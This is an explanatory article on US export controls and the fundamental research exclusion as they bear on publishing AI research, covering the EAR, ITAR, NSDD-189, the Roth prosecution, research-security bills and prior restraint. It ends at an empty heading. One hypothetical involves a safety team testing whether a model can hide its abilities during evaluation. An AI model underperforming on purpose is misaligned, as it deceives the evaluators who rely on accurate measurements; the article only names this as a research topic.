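# The Fundamental Research Exclusion and Export Controls on Publishing AI Findings

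## How export controls reach information

The fundamental research exclusion is a rule in United States export control law that lets scientists share the results of openly publishable research with foreigners without a government license. The Reagan administration set out the principle in 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive's definition, which Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021) reproduces, covers basic and applied research whose results scientists share broadly, and excludes proprietary and industrial work. The exclusion matters because American export controls apply to information as well as goods, so an emailed formula or a conversation in a California laboratory can count as an export.

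AI developers and outside researchers test what AI systems can do and how they fail. A few legal definitions determine whether they may share their findings freely. For example, a researcher may be free to post a method on a public website but need a license to send the same method, as a trade secret, to one person abroad.

### Who regulates what

Three federal departments run most of the system, each under its own statute. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, lays out the division:

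| Department and office | Statute | Regulations | Subject matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce: Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) | Export Administration Regulations (EAR) | Civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology |
| State: Directorate of Defense Trade Controls | Arms Export Control Act of 1976 | International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) | Weapons, other military items and their technical data |
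| Treasury: Office of Foreign Assets Control | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Sanctions regulations | Dealings with sanctioned countries, companies and people |

Dual-use items have both civilian applications and military, terrorist or law-enforcement ones. Most commercial AI is dual-use, and Cremean gives language models, self-driving cars, facial recognition and cybersecurity tools as examples. The State Department controls AI that a manufacturer builds into a weapons system. A few other agencies control narrower categories, such as the Energy Department, which controls technology for producing special nuclear material. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, excludes any item that another agency controls exclusively. People who study AI systems therefore usually need to check the EAR first, and the ITAR become relevant when the work concerns weapons.

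### Technology, software and model weights

Suppose a researcher at an American university has developed a new method for training AI models but has not published it. On Monday she emails a description to a colleague abroad. On Tuesday she explains the method to a foreign student in her lab, and on Friday she posts it on a public website.

The EAR apply to the method only if it is "technology", which has a narrower meaning in the regulations than in ordinary speech. DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Defense Department's technology security office, reprints the definition, which is "information necessary" for developing, producing or using an item, or for operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling or refurbishing one. Technology can take any form, including a manual, a formula, a spoken remark or something a visitor learns by looking at a machine. According to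 SLAC's *Export Controlled Technology*, a guide from a national laboratory at Stanford, "development" includes every stage before serial production, including design research. A training method plausibly qualifies, because training is a stage in making a model. Information that does not meet the definition is outside the export licensing rules, even if someone considers it sensitive.

The State Department's counterpart to technology is "technical data", which Berkeley Lab says includes forms such as blueprints, plans, instructions and documentation. The term excludes information in the public domain and the general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles that schools and universities teach.

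Software is a separate category, which University of Washington's *Software* defines as a collection of computer programs fixed in a tangible medium. Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler then turns it into object code, the instructions that a processor carries out, as University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code* explains. Showing controlled source code to a foreigner inside the United States may be an export, but giving them object code there is not.

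AI models fit these categories awkwardly. A working model consists of its architecture and its weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) treats access to the weights as probably a release of technology. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on private machines and train it further. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send prompts and receive answers over the internet without ever holding the weights or the source code. Downloading a model therefore transfers it from one person to another in a way that using a hosted model does not, and much of the argument over AI and export controls depends on that difference.

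### Export, release and deemed export

The EAR first defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". Monday's email qualifies whatever the colleague's nationality, because even an American citizen working in Paris is outside the country.

Encrypting the email would probably not help, because the colleague is meant to read it. BIS exempts unclassified technology sent or stored under end-to-end encryption, provided that the encryption meets federal standards and nobody deliberately stores the data in a listed country of concern. But the exemption only covers the data while it is unreadable. Giving someone a password or decryption key, knowing that it will reveal technology without a required license, needs the same authorization as sending the technology itself.

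A conversation within the United States can be an export if it releases technology or source code to a foreign person. A release occurs when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals the technology or source code, or when someone exchanges it with a foreign person in speech or writing. A release inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to the foreign person's own country. University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* justifies the rule on the grounds that working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information.

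The word "reveals" narrows this definition. BIS adopted the present wording in a June 2016 rule, partly to bring the EAR's vocabulary closer to the ITAR's (BIS 2016). According to the Harvard Law Review, the bureau said in the same rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access to technology is not a release. A student who walks past a screen has probably received no technology, but one who hears the researcher explain the method step by step has.

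Whether someone counts as foreign depends more on citizenship and residency than on birthplace. The deemed export rule does not apply to U.S. citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders) or "protected individuals", according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. For everyone else, the EAR use the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR are stricter. They treat a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. A student who was born a Chinese citizen, later became a Canadian citizen, and has not since gained citizenship or permanent residency elsewhere is treated as Canadian under the EAR but as both Chinese and Canadian under the ITAR.

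American-origin technology remains subject to the EAR wherever it is, unless one of the exclusions applies. If the colleague passes the method to a third country, or explains it to someone from a third country in his own laboratory, that is a "reexport" and may also need a license. He may also have to obey his own country's export laws, and complying with one country's rules is no defence under the other's.

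### When an export needs a license

Under BIS's *Part 736*, a person may export without a license unless the regulations require one. BIS's *Part 732*, a guide to using the regulations, starts with what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. It also covers the recipient's other activities, since supporting a weapons program can rule out an otherwise harmless deal.

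An exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN, made up of a digit, a letter and three more digits. The first digit identifies one of ten categories, and the letter identifies one of five product groups. For example, 5E002 covers encryption technology. The 5 stands for telecommunications and information security, and the E stands for technology. The related software is in 5D002, where D stands for software. BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* lists the categories and groups.

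An ECCN lists one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter looks up these reasons in the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons. An X in the relevant box means the export needs a license, unless a published license exception covers it, so the same file may go freely to one country and need a license for another. For Tuesday's conversation, the exporter runs the same check with the student's country as the destination.

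Anything that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99, a residual class. The training method would probably be EAR99. Cremean describes existing controls on AI software as narrow and aimed at niche closed-weight systems, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule that would have given model weights an ECCN. If the researcher had instead invented a way of making advanced chips, she would have to search group E of category 3, electronics.

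The Country Chart does not apply to an EAR99 method, but sending one can still require a license if it goes to an embargoed country, to a recipient whom BIS has restricted, or for an end use that part 744 of the EAR prohibits without permission. On the facts given, Monday's email would need a license only if the method were subject to the EAR and either met one of these conditions or had an ECCN with an X on the chart for the colleague's country.

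BIS can also impose a new license requirement on a particular company by privately sending it an "is-informed" letter, which specifies the transactions that now need a license. Commerce used such a letter in June 2026 to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two of its models. Under the EAR's provisions on foreign-made products, only two named officials may give or direct such a notice, and if they give it orally, a signed written version must follow within two working days. A company that receives no letter must still meet the ordinary requirements.

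As enacted in 2018, ECRA punished a wilful violation with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty was $300,000, adjustable for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Commerce can also revoke licenses and bar a violator from exporting. People other than the sender can be liable too, because BIS prohibits anyone from storing, using or forwarding an item they know was exported in violation of the rules.

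### Classified, controlled and outside the rules

Export-controlled information is usually not classified, although researchers sometimes assume that it is secret. The government designates information as classified for national security reasons, and access to it requires a clearance. A company may produce controlled information without any official ever seeing it, and an American colleague may read it without a license. The owner has to work out the information's status, and BIS holds exporters responsible if they get it wrong. The terms are easy to confuse because exporters call finding an item's ECCN "classifying" it.

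Classification and export controls can overlap. Berkeley Lab notes that technical data under the ITAR includes classified information about weapons. But most controlled technology is unclassified, and much of it can be exported to most destinations without a license.

Some information is not subject to the EAR, so sharing it requires no license under the Country Chart. BIS includes in this group information that is published, results from fundamental research, is taught in a catalogue course or its teaching laboratory, or appears in an open patent application. Any of these exclusions could change the answer for the first two acts in the example. If the researcher is free to publish her results and intends to, the method is probably fundamental research, and neither the email nor the conversation needs a license. Sending a manuscript to a foreign co-author with the intention of making it public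 also counts as publication. If she and her university have decided to keep the method as a trade secret, the exclusion no longer applies and both acts need the full check.

Friday's post makes the method available in every country, including those to which a private email might have needed a license. But unclassified technology is no longer subject to the EAR once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting the method behind a login for selected partners would not have that effect. Under the wording of the rule, Friday's post also would not excuse an unlicensed email she sent on Monday if the method was a controlled trade secret at the time, because technology becomes published "when it has been made available to the public".

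The exclusion for published material does not cover classified information, and BIS still controls certain published encryption software and some computer files for making firearms. A separate rule bars "U.S. persons" from transmitting material or performing a service without a license if they know it will support the making of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. This rule applies even to technology outside the EAR. Posting a paper for general readers therefore differs from sending it to someone the sender knows is building such a weapon, which can break the law even though the paper is public.

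## What counts as fundamental research

### The Corson report

The exclusion grew out of a Cold War dispute over how much the Soviet Union was gaining from open American science. According to Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, Washington policymakers had debated restraints on scientific communication since 1976, when the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, produced the Bucy report. By the early 1980s, government restrictions had reached American classrooms and laboratories, and officials usually justified them on national security grounds, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Introduction to the Shattuck Report*.

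The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of whether the country needed such controls. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel. The panel published its findings as *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report.

The panel agreed that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, much of it useful to the Soviet military. The Soviets had also given intelligence assignments to some of the people they sent on scientific exchanges. But the panel found that universities and open publication accounted for very little of the loss. It was more troubled by visitors acquiring "know-how", the practical skill that comes from working on a research project for a long time.

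The panel also argued that controls could slow research, keep results from reaching American companies and the military, and make it harder for universities to train scientists. It preferred what it called "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy, meaning that the United States should stay ahead of the Soviet Union by doing better research.

The panel recommended leaving university research entirely unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all four of these conditions:

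- The technology was developing rapidly, and basic science soon led to applications.
- It had identifiable direct military uses, or it was dual-use and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other possible sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

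Some work would meet all four conditions without justifying classification. The panel called this a "gray area" and gave the example of campus research on integrated circuits that was merging into manufacturing technology. It proposed letting the government bar nationals of designated countries from gray-area projects that the government funded. The funding agency could also have 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, but could not order them. The panel advised against using the EAR or the ITAR to control gray areas in government-funded university research.

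### National Security Decision Directive 189

President Reagan's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), known as NSDD-189, counts basic or applied research as fundamental if its results are ordinarily "published and shared broadly within the scientific community", unlike those of proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. The directive is dated 21 September 1985, and the White House (1985) announced the policy six days later.

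The directive makes classification the means of controlling research. Before awarding a grant or contract, a federal agency must decide whether to classify the work. If the agency classifies it, it controls the results through standard classification procedures. Otherwise, the agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report the work unless a statute allows it. Agencies must also periodically review existing grants and contracts for potential classification.

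This policy left out the Corson panel's gray area. An agency that wanted to control a project's results now had to classify them, and most universities refused classified work. The rule therefore discouraged agencies from restricting research merely because it might turn out to be sensitive.

The exception for "applicable U.S. Statutes" weakened the rule from the start, because Congress had already passed export control statutes that covered unclassified information. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, calls the exception a loophole. A memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive emphasised that agencies could still control unclassified information where a statute expressly gave them that authority. It did not mention any need for caution.

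The directive also applies only to federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, so a company that pays for its own research gets no protection from it. It is a president's instruction to federal agencies rather than a law, so a later president could withdraw it without Congress's approval. A researcher accused of an illegal export would have to rely on the export regulations, which have the force of law.

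Later administrations have kept the directive. In early 2001 COGR, an association of research universities, stressed that nobody had revoked it. The association was worried because Congress had recently moved satellites, including research satellites, out of the Commerce Department's jurisdiction. In November 2001 Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, wrote that the policy would remain in effect while the Bush administration reviewed export controls affecting basic research.

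The Defense Department reaffirmed the directive in a memorandum on contracted fundamental research, which AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted* reproduces. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide to research contracts between universities and companies, dates the memorandum to May 2010 and says the guidance was meant to stop the department from restricting the results of fundamental research in ordinary cases.

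NSDD-189 was still in force in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, a legal commentary. But the government has also added research-security rules. In January 2021 the first Trump administration issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which described the open research environment as under threat. The Biden administration then told agencies to collect more information from the universities they fund and to require those universities to have security programs. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, commits agencies to protecting security-related research from foreign theft without unduly slowing innovation.

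### The EAR rule, clause by clause

The EAR make the principle a binding rule and extend it beyond federally funded work. The rule is 15 CFR 734.8, in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Its current wording dates from the June 2016 revision of the EAR's definitions. Under paragraph (a), technology or software is not subject to the EAR if it "arises during, or results from, fundamental research" and is intended to be published. The later paragraphs and notes define these terms.

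Paragraph (c) covers research in science, engineering and mathematics. The results must be of a kind that researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The paragraph does not mention universities or federal money and, unlike NSDD-189, it does not contrast fundamental research with industrial development. A company can therefore do fundamental research under the EAR, even on something close to a product, if it meets the other conditions.

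**Intent to publish.** Under paragraph (b), researchers count as intending to publish a result "to the extent that" they are free to publish it without restriction. A biologist who is free to publish all her data but writes up only half of it can probably still discuss the other half with a foreign student. In its *Deemed Exports FAQs*, BIS counts research intended for publication as fundamental whether or not a journal accepts it.

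Researchers usually lose the exclusion by accepting a contract that restricts publication. If a chip company funds a professor's work under an agreement that lets the company block any paper, her results fall outside the exclusion. The test is whether researchers are free to publish, so the veto probably has this effect even if the company never uses it. A promise in a separate confidentiality agreement could have the same effect.

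If the professor loses the exclusion, any technology or software in her results must go through the ordinary license check, but she may not need a license.

Research can go through some kinds of review before publication and still qualify for the exclusion. A university may review a paper solely to protect patent rights, if this delays publication only temporarily. The rule sets no maximum delay. A sponsor may review a paper solely to make sure it does not reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied. The chip company could therefore ask the professor to remove its unpublished circuit diagrams, but it could not remove her finding that the circuits fail. Scientists who work for a federal agency or a federally funded research center may also go through their employer's review system.

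Outside that system, a paper that researchers voluntarily submit for government review counts as intended for publication when they release it in line with the review and any resulting controls. If the government funds the work and imposes specific security controls, the results qualify only once the researchers have satisfied those controls and are free to publish. Such controls include a government right to withhold permission for publication and a ban on foreign participants. A clause that only reminds researchers to obey export control laws does not count. Berkeley Lab tells its staff more simply that accepting a citizenship-based limit on the research team takes a project outside the exclusion.

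**Changes of mind.** When a laboratory starts a project openly but later decides to keep a result as a trade secret, that result becomes subject to the EAR if it is otherwise within their scope. If a sponsor's publication restriction expires, or the sponsor removes it, the results qualify for the exclusion from then on. The wording does not appear to excuse an unlicensed export made while the restriction was in force.

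**Inputs and equipment.** The exclusion covers the results of research, but not controlled technology or software supplied for the research. If a manufacturer gives the professor controlled, unpublished specifications for a chipmaking machine, she may need a license before showing them to her foreign student, although he can read the draft paper freely. The exclusion doesn't cover physical goods either, so shipping a prototype abroad requires the usual check even if its full design is about to appear in a journal. Stanford warns its researchers about similar problems when a project uses restricted information from an outside company or when the main research takes place abroad.

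### The narrower ITAR version

The State Department has its own exclusion for technical data about military items. Section 120.34 of the ITAR includes fundamental research in its definition of the public domain, but only research at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States. Research in an American weapons company's own laboratories therefore does not qualify, nor does research at a Canadian university.

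According to the text that Oklahoma State University reproduces, university research loses the ITAR protection if the university or its researchers accept restrictions on publishing the resulting scientific and technical information, or if the federal government funds the research under specific access and dissemination controls that protect the information. In Stony Brook University's side-by-side copy of the two agencies' rules, the ITAR text lacks the EAR's detailed notes on what happens when a company changes its mind or a restriction expires.

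Whether a company can claim the fundamental research exclusion therefore depends on which regulations apply to its work. A company studying how a general-purpose language model fails can try to use the EAR exclusion. Research on failures in a military drone's targeting system will probably involve ITAR technical data, for which a company's own laboratory has no fundamental research exclusion.

### *United States v. Roth*

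The best-known prosecution of an American academic under these rules was that of John Reece Roth, an electrical engineering professor at the University of Tennessee and an expert on plasma, a gas of charged particles. In 2004 the Air Force hired a small company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, to develop plasma devices that could help control military drones in flight. Roth owned a minority stake in the company and worked on the project as a consultant. The Sixth Circuit's *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011) describes what happened next.

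The project had a design phase followed by a testing phase, and Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that the testing phase was subject to export controls. The contract and subcontract also incorporated federal rules that barred foreign nationals from the project. Roth nevertheless proposed two graduate assistants, an American and a Chinese citizen named Xin Dai. The company tried to separate their work so that only the American would handle the controlled data, but Dai eventually gained access to the project's weekly reports. An Iranian student had access to a device the team had built to test the plasma equipment.

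When Roth proposed that the Iranian student replace Dai, the university's export control officer became involved. Roth told her the project was military but its subject was in the public domain. She concluded that the data was controlled and warned him not to take anything from the second phase abroad. In May 2006 he travelled to China with a paper copy of a weekly report, electronic copies of other reports on a flash drive, and a laptop containing a separate weapons research proposal. Nobody opened the electronic files on the trip, but Roth had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

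A jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, fifteen counts of exporting defense articles and services without a license, and wire fraud. On appeal, he argued that his data did not concern a military item because the team planned to test the devices on a commercial aircraft first. The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument and upheld the convictions, holding that the controls applied at every stage. The ITAR definition of technical data includes information required for design and development, and the project's final goal was a military drone.

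The court also held that prosecutors had to prove only that Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, not that he knew his data was on the Munitions List, the State Department's list of controlled military items. The warnings and the subcontract made that knowledge much easier to prove. The Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison* records a sentence of 48 months, with two years of supervised release. Export Law Blog's *Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Roth Appeal* (2011) reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in October 2011. The Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *University professor is Arms Control Act violator* calls his conviction the first for a deemed export.

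None of Roth's grounds of appeal relied on the fundamental research exclusion, so the court did not rule on its exact scope. But the case shows why he would have struggled to use the exclusion. He worked at an American university and had published on plasma for years, but this project had government funding and specific limits on who could take part. Those limits meet the second ITAR condition for losing the exclusion. The public availability of his earlier papers did not make the new test data public.

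### A company laboratory that publishes a paper but keeps its model

The Roth project was military and had explicit contract terms. Commercial AI research is usually less clear-cut. In a hypothetical case, a safety team at an American AI company tests whether the company's newest model can hide its abilities during an evaluation. The company funds the work itself and plans to publish the team's methods and results in a paper, but it will keep the testing code and the model weights private. One member of the team is an Indian citizen on a work visa.

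The company can use the EAR exclusion even though it is neither a university nor a recipient of federal money. It first has to show that researchers ordinarily publish results of this kind. The definition does not specify whether to look at the whole field, the company's own practice or the individual project. The company has a good argument if AI researchers routinely publish similar tests and it does so itself. Its argument is weaker if it usually keeps such results internal and publishes only the favorable ones.

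The team must also be free to publish, but company employees normally need their managers' permission. The rule for sponsors lets them check a paper for proprietary information they furnished, and the company could use that check to keep details of the model's design out. A general right to cancel the paper over embarrassing results looks much more like a restriction on publication.

However, the notes to the rule expressly mention companies that decide to restrict their research results, and make those results subject to the EAR "once a decision is made". This wording suggests a company's ordinary control over its staff does not disqualify all of their work in advance. The company would have a stronger case if it approved publication in writing at the start and limited its later review to proprietary details and patents. The team could then discuss its methods and findings with the Indian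 colleague, or send them to a co-author abroad, without an export license.

The code and weights need separate treatment. Because the rule protects research "to the extent that" researchers are free to publish it, the company can publish one part of a project and withhold another. Its decision to withhold the code does not spoil the paper, and its decision to publish the paper does not free the code. The materials in this example divide as follows:

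| Material | What the company does | Position under the EAR exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and findings in the paper | Commits to publishing them | Covered, including in drafts and conversations |
| Technical details cut from the draft | Decides to keep them private | Not covered after that decision |
| Testing code written for the project | Keeps it proprietary | Not covered |
| Weights of the existing model | Supplies them to the team as a private input | Not covered |
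| Servers and chips | Supplies them as equipment | Never covered, because they are goods |

The code and weights lose protection for different reasons. The team wrote the code during the research, so it might have qualified if the company had been willing to release it. The weights existed before the project, and the company supplied them so the team could run its tests. They would be a proprietary input even if the company published everything the team learned from them.

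The Indian colleague may well need to read the source code or handle the weights, and the company would then have to treat that access as a possible deemed export to India. Because the software controls Cremean describes are narrow, the company would often need no license unless BIS listed the model or sent the company an is-informed letter. Neither step would by itself remove the published findings from the exclusion.

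Agreements with outside partners can also affect whether research qualifies as fundamental. If a customer supplies confidential data and demands approval of the final paper, the team has accepted a restriction on publication. If the team voluntarily sends a draft to the government for review, the results can still qualify once the team releases them in line with that review. But if the company signs a contract that lets the government forbid publication, the results don't qualify while that power lasts. A similar veto held by an international review board would have the same effect.

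### The dispute over open research

Supporters of the exclusion use much the same reasoning as the Corson panel. In 2019 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, wrote a report on research security for the National Science Foundation. The group acknowledged that some foreign governments were trying to influence American research improperly, but it recommended treating hidden foreign ties as a research integrity problem, to be handled through disclosure and investigation. It supported reaffirming NSDD-189 and opposed new intermediate controls on areas of unclassified fundamental research.

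University associations have defended the same boundary. COGR argued in 2001 that classification was the proper way to keep sensitive research secret, and the Association of American Universities has publicised the Pentagon's reaffirmation. Their position is practical because a professor can find out whether a project is classified before starting it, much more easily than she can predict which unclassified results an official might later consider too useful to China.

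The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argues that this system relies too much on trust. It is concerned about "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian research to strengthen its armed forces. According to Mondaq, a House report in autumn 2025 described joint institutes, talent programs and university partnerships as routes by which American-funded research reached the Chinese military.

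In a later report, the committee released more than 700 pages of records from investigations of researchers who had received federal grants. According to Financial Express' *What is the SIRA Act*, the records describe undisclosed foreign jobs, payments from Chinese institutions and conflicting commitments, some of which lasted years. The committee concluded that universities cannot police these risks alone.

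This is good evidence that disclosure rules have failed in some cases, but weaker evidence against the exclusion itself. A researcher who hides a Chinese salary has broken a disclosure rule whether or not his results are publishable, and Chinese scientists can read an openly published paper without joining the project. The committee's best argument is about know-how, which also troubled the Corson panel. A collaborator working in a laboratory can learn techniques that never appear in the final paper. JASON's approach would miss such a transfer if everyone involved had disclosed their ties honestly.

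Congress has mostly acted by restricting funding. Section 238 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 bars the Pentagon from funding universities specifically to conduct fundamental research in collaboration with listed foreign academic institutions or their employees. Section 215 of the 2026 act extended the ban to that year's funds. The Pentagon can grant waivers. Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026) puts the number of listed institutions at 130. Most are in China, and the rest are in Russia and Iran. The Pentagon added prominent civilian universities to the list in July 2026.

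In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to audit their ties to listed entities and report within two weeks. The American Council on Education objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. By October all 30 had finished, and the audits had led to more than 80 termination-related actions, according to the Pentagon release *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*, published by the St Kitts Nevis Observer. Some of these actions were precautionary and ended relationships with unlisted entities, which the text of the ban does not require.

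The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in both chambers in September 2025 as H.R. 5253 and S. 2755, was still a proposal in March 2026. It would extend a similar funding ban to every federal agency and cover more Chinese institutions. A proposed amendment to the 2026 defense act would have required universities to track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they changed jobs, but Congress left it out.

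The broadest bill is the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, or SIRA Act. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, and Senator Jim Banks introduced it on 14 May 2026, according to Liberty Times' *美推新法案 阻中國科研竊密* (2026). It would stop federally funded institutions from running joint projects, co-authoring studies, sharing data or exchanging staff with entities on the government's restricted lists. The bill would allow limited waivers for national security, science or public health if Congress is notified, according to Asianet Newsable's *US lawmakers introduce bill to block China from federal research*. In October 2026, the committee was still urging Congress to pass it.

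These measures put conditions on federal funding and reportedly do not amend section 734.8. If the SIRA Act passed, it could bar a federally funded laboratory from writing a paper with a listed Chinese university, even if the results needed no export license. A privately funded AI company could still use the EAR exclusion for the same findings.

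## Publication, source code and free speech

### How information becomes published

The fundamental research exclusion matters most before results come out, because a second rule, 15 CFR 734.7, removes unclassified technology and software from the EAR once they are "published". This rule applies whether or not the material came from fundamental research. A chip company's manufacturing secret is not fundamental research, but the EAR no longer apply to it if the company posts it on a public website.

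The August 2026 text in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online edition of the rule, gives five examples of making information available to the public without restrictions on passing it on:

- Subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy the information.
- Libraries and other collections open to the public.
- Unlimited distribution at a conference, meeting or exhibition that the interested public can generally attend.
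- Public dissemination in any other form, including on a public website.
- Submission of a manuscript or similar material to certain recipients, with the intention of making it public if they accept it.

The words "such as" introduce the list, so other routes can also qualify. An article in a journal that charges for access can qualify, since anyone can pay. A report that a company sells only to customers who promise not to pass it on does not qualify, however many customers there are.

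The last example lets researchers share drafts. A manuscript, dataset, formula or algorithm counts as published as soon as its author submits it, provided the author intends it to be made public if accepted. The author can submit it to co-authors in any country, to editors and reviewers of journals, magazines, newspapers and trade publications in any country, to researchers doing fundamental research, or to the organisers of open conferences. Without this provision, a researcher might need a license to send a paper to a reviewer in Beijing, even if the paper would be freely available online a month later. Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* reproduces an older set of official answers, which confirms that an author needs no license to send a paper to a foreign journal's editors.

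The test is what the author intends when she submits the draft, so the submission should not become an illegal export if the draft is later rejected. An engineer who sends a controlled design to a foreign customer and mentions that he may write it up one day has not submitted it for publication.

The exclusion has a practical basis, because requiring a license for one recipient achieves little when everyone else can download the same file. It also has a constitutional basis; the Harvard Law Review describes the rule as codifying First Amendment values of free access to information. In *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, Massey (2025), a Marine Corps lawyer, sees a weakness here because people can use open-source code without a transaction, so restrictions that attach to transactions do not stop foreign adversaries from getting it.

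### Whether publishing needs permission

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), nobody needs permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to publish unclassified technology or software, except for certain encryption software and firearm files. Section 734.7 contains no approval step, and BIS explains in its guidance that some technologies need no authorization "because they are already published".

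The rule would be nearly useless if the word "already" made the upload itself an unlicensed export. The rule lists posting on a public website as a way to publish, and it benefits only technology that the EAR would otherwise cover. A strict reader could argue for that reading because technology becomes published when someone has made it available, so the EAR still applied at the moment of upload.

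This freedom concerns the EAR alone, so an employee who posts her employer's trade secrets may still have to answer to her employer.

Section 120.34 of the ITAR, by contrast, lists public release as one way that technical data can enter the public domain, but only "after approval by the cognizant U.S. government department or agency". The State Department has claimed that this language requires people to get approval before they publish. In June 2015 it proposed a rule under which technical data released without authorization would stay outside the public domain, and it described the proposal as a more explicit statement of an existing requirement. It did not adopt that wording in its 2016 revision, but the approval language remains. The Justice Department had already warned in 1978 that using the ITAR to license the publication of privately developed cryptography raised serious First Amendment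 problems.

The ITAR also recognise distribution at open conferences only if the conference is in the United States, a limit the EAR do not have. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* tells researchers that what counts as publicly available depends on which regulations apply. A team that finds a flaw in a general-purpose language model can post its findings without asking the government, but the State Department's position is that the team must ask first if the flaw is in a military drone's targeting system.

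### Encryption software and gun files

Under the two EAR exceptions, a file can remain subject to government control after it is published. Published encryption software in ECCN 5D002 remains subject to the EAR unless it meets conditions in section 742.15(b). For years, a programmer who posted such source code had to email its internet address, or a copy, to BIS and to a contact at the National Security Agency. Since March 2021 this requirement has applied only to "non-standard cryptography", meaning methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published. A programmer who invents a cipher and posts the code must therefore still send the notice, but she does not have to wait for a reply. Compiled object code is also not subject to the EAR if it is publicly available and its source code meets the conditions.

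This exception covers only software, so a paper explaining the new cipher is outside the EAR under the ordinary rules. Even a printed book of encryption source code is outside the EAR, but the same code on a disk must meet the conditions. This distinction dates from the 1990s, when it caused several of the lawsuits described below.

The exception for firearm files is newer and stricter. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) listed only the encryption exception. Commerce added the firearm exception in January 2020, when it took over responsibility for many ordinary firearms from the State Department. The exception covers software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, that someone posts online in a form "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. The rule gives G-code, a language for instructing such machines, as an example. A written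 guide to gunsmithing does not meet this description, and a design file that still needs conversion before printing may not either.

A public file that does meet it still needs the ordinary license check. Since a public post reaches every country at once, the poster must either get licenses or keep foreign visitors out. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that distributes files for printing guns, screens visitors to its website and excludes people outside the United States, according to Judge Krause (2026) in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*.

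Neither exception mentions AI, but BIS created the second by amending its own regulation, and it could add a third for model weights the same way. The First Amendment would be the main obstacle.

### Prior restraint and *The Progressive*

A prior restraint is a court order or licensing rule that stops people from speaking or publishing in advance, rather than punishing them afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Court set conditions for licensing systems. A censor must decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal, and prove that the material is unprotected.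 A rule requiring scientists to get an export license before publishing a paper would be open to challenge under both lines of cases.

*United States v. The Progressive* (1979) is the best-known example of a court stopping the publication of a technical article. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin, about how a hydrogen bomb works. He said he had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design even if a private person works it out independently. The Act also expressly allows courts to issue injunctions.

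Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that building a bomb also required great industrial resources. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country get a bomb sooner, and that mistakenly ruling for the magazine could be irreversible.

The magazine appealed, but the government dropped the case that September after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The Court of Appeals therefore never reviewed the injunction, and the magazine ran the article in November. The decision binds no other court. It is also weak support for restricting AI papers, because Warren relied on a statute that specifically covered the subject and on the danger of nuclear war. The EAR, by contrast, stop controlling unclassified technology once it is published.

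### The encryption cases

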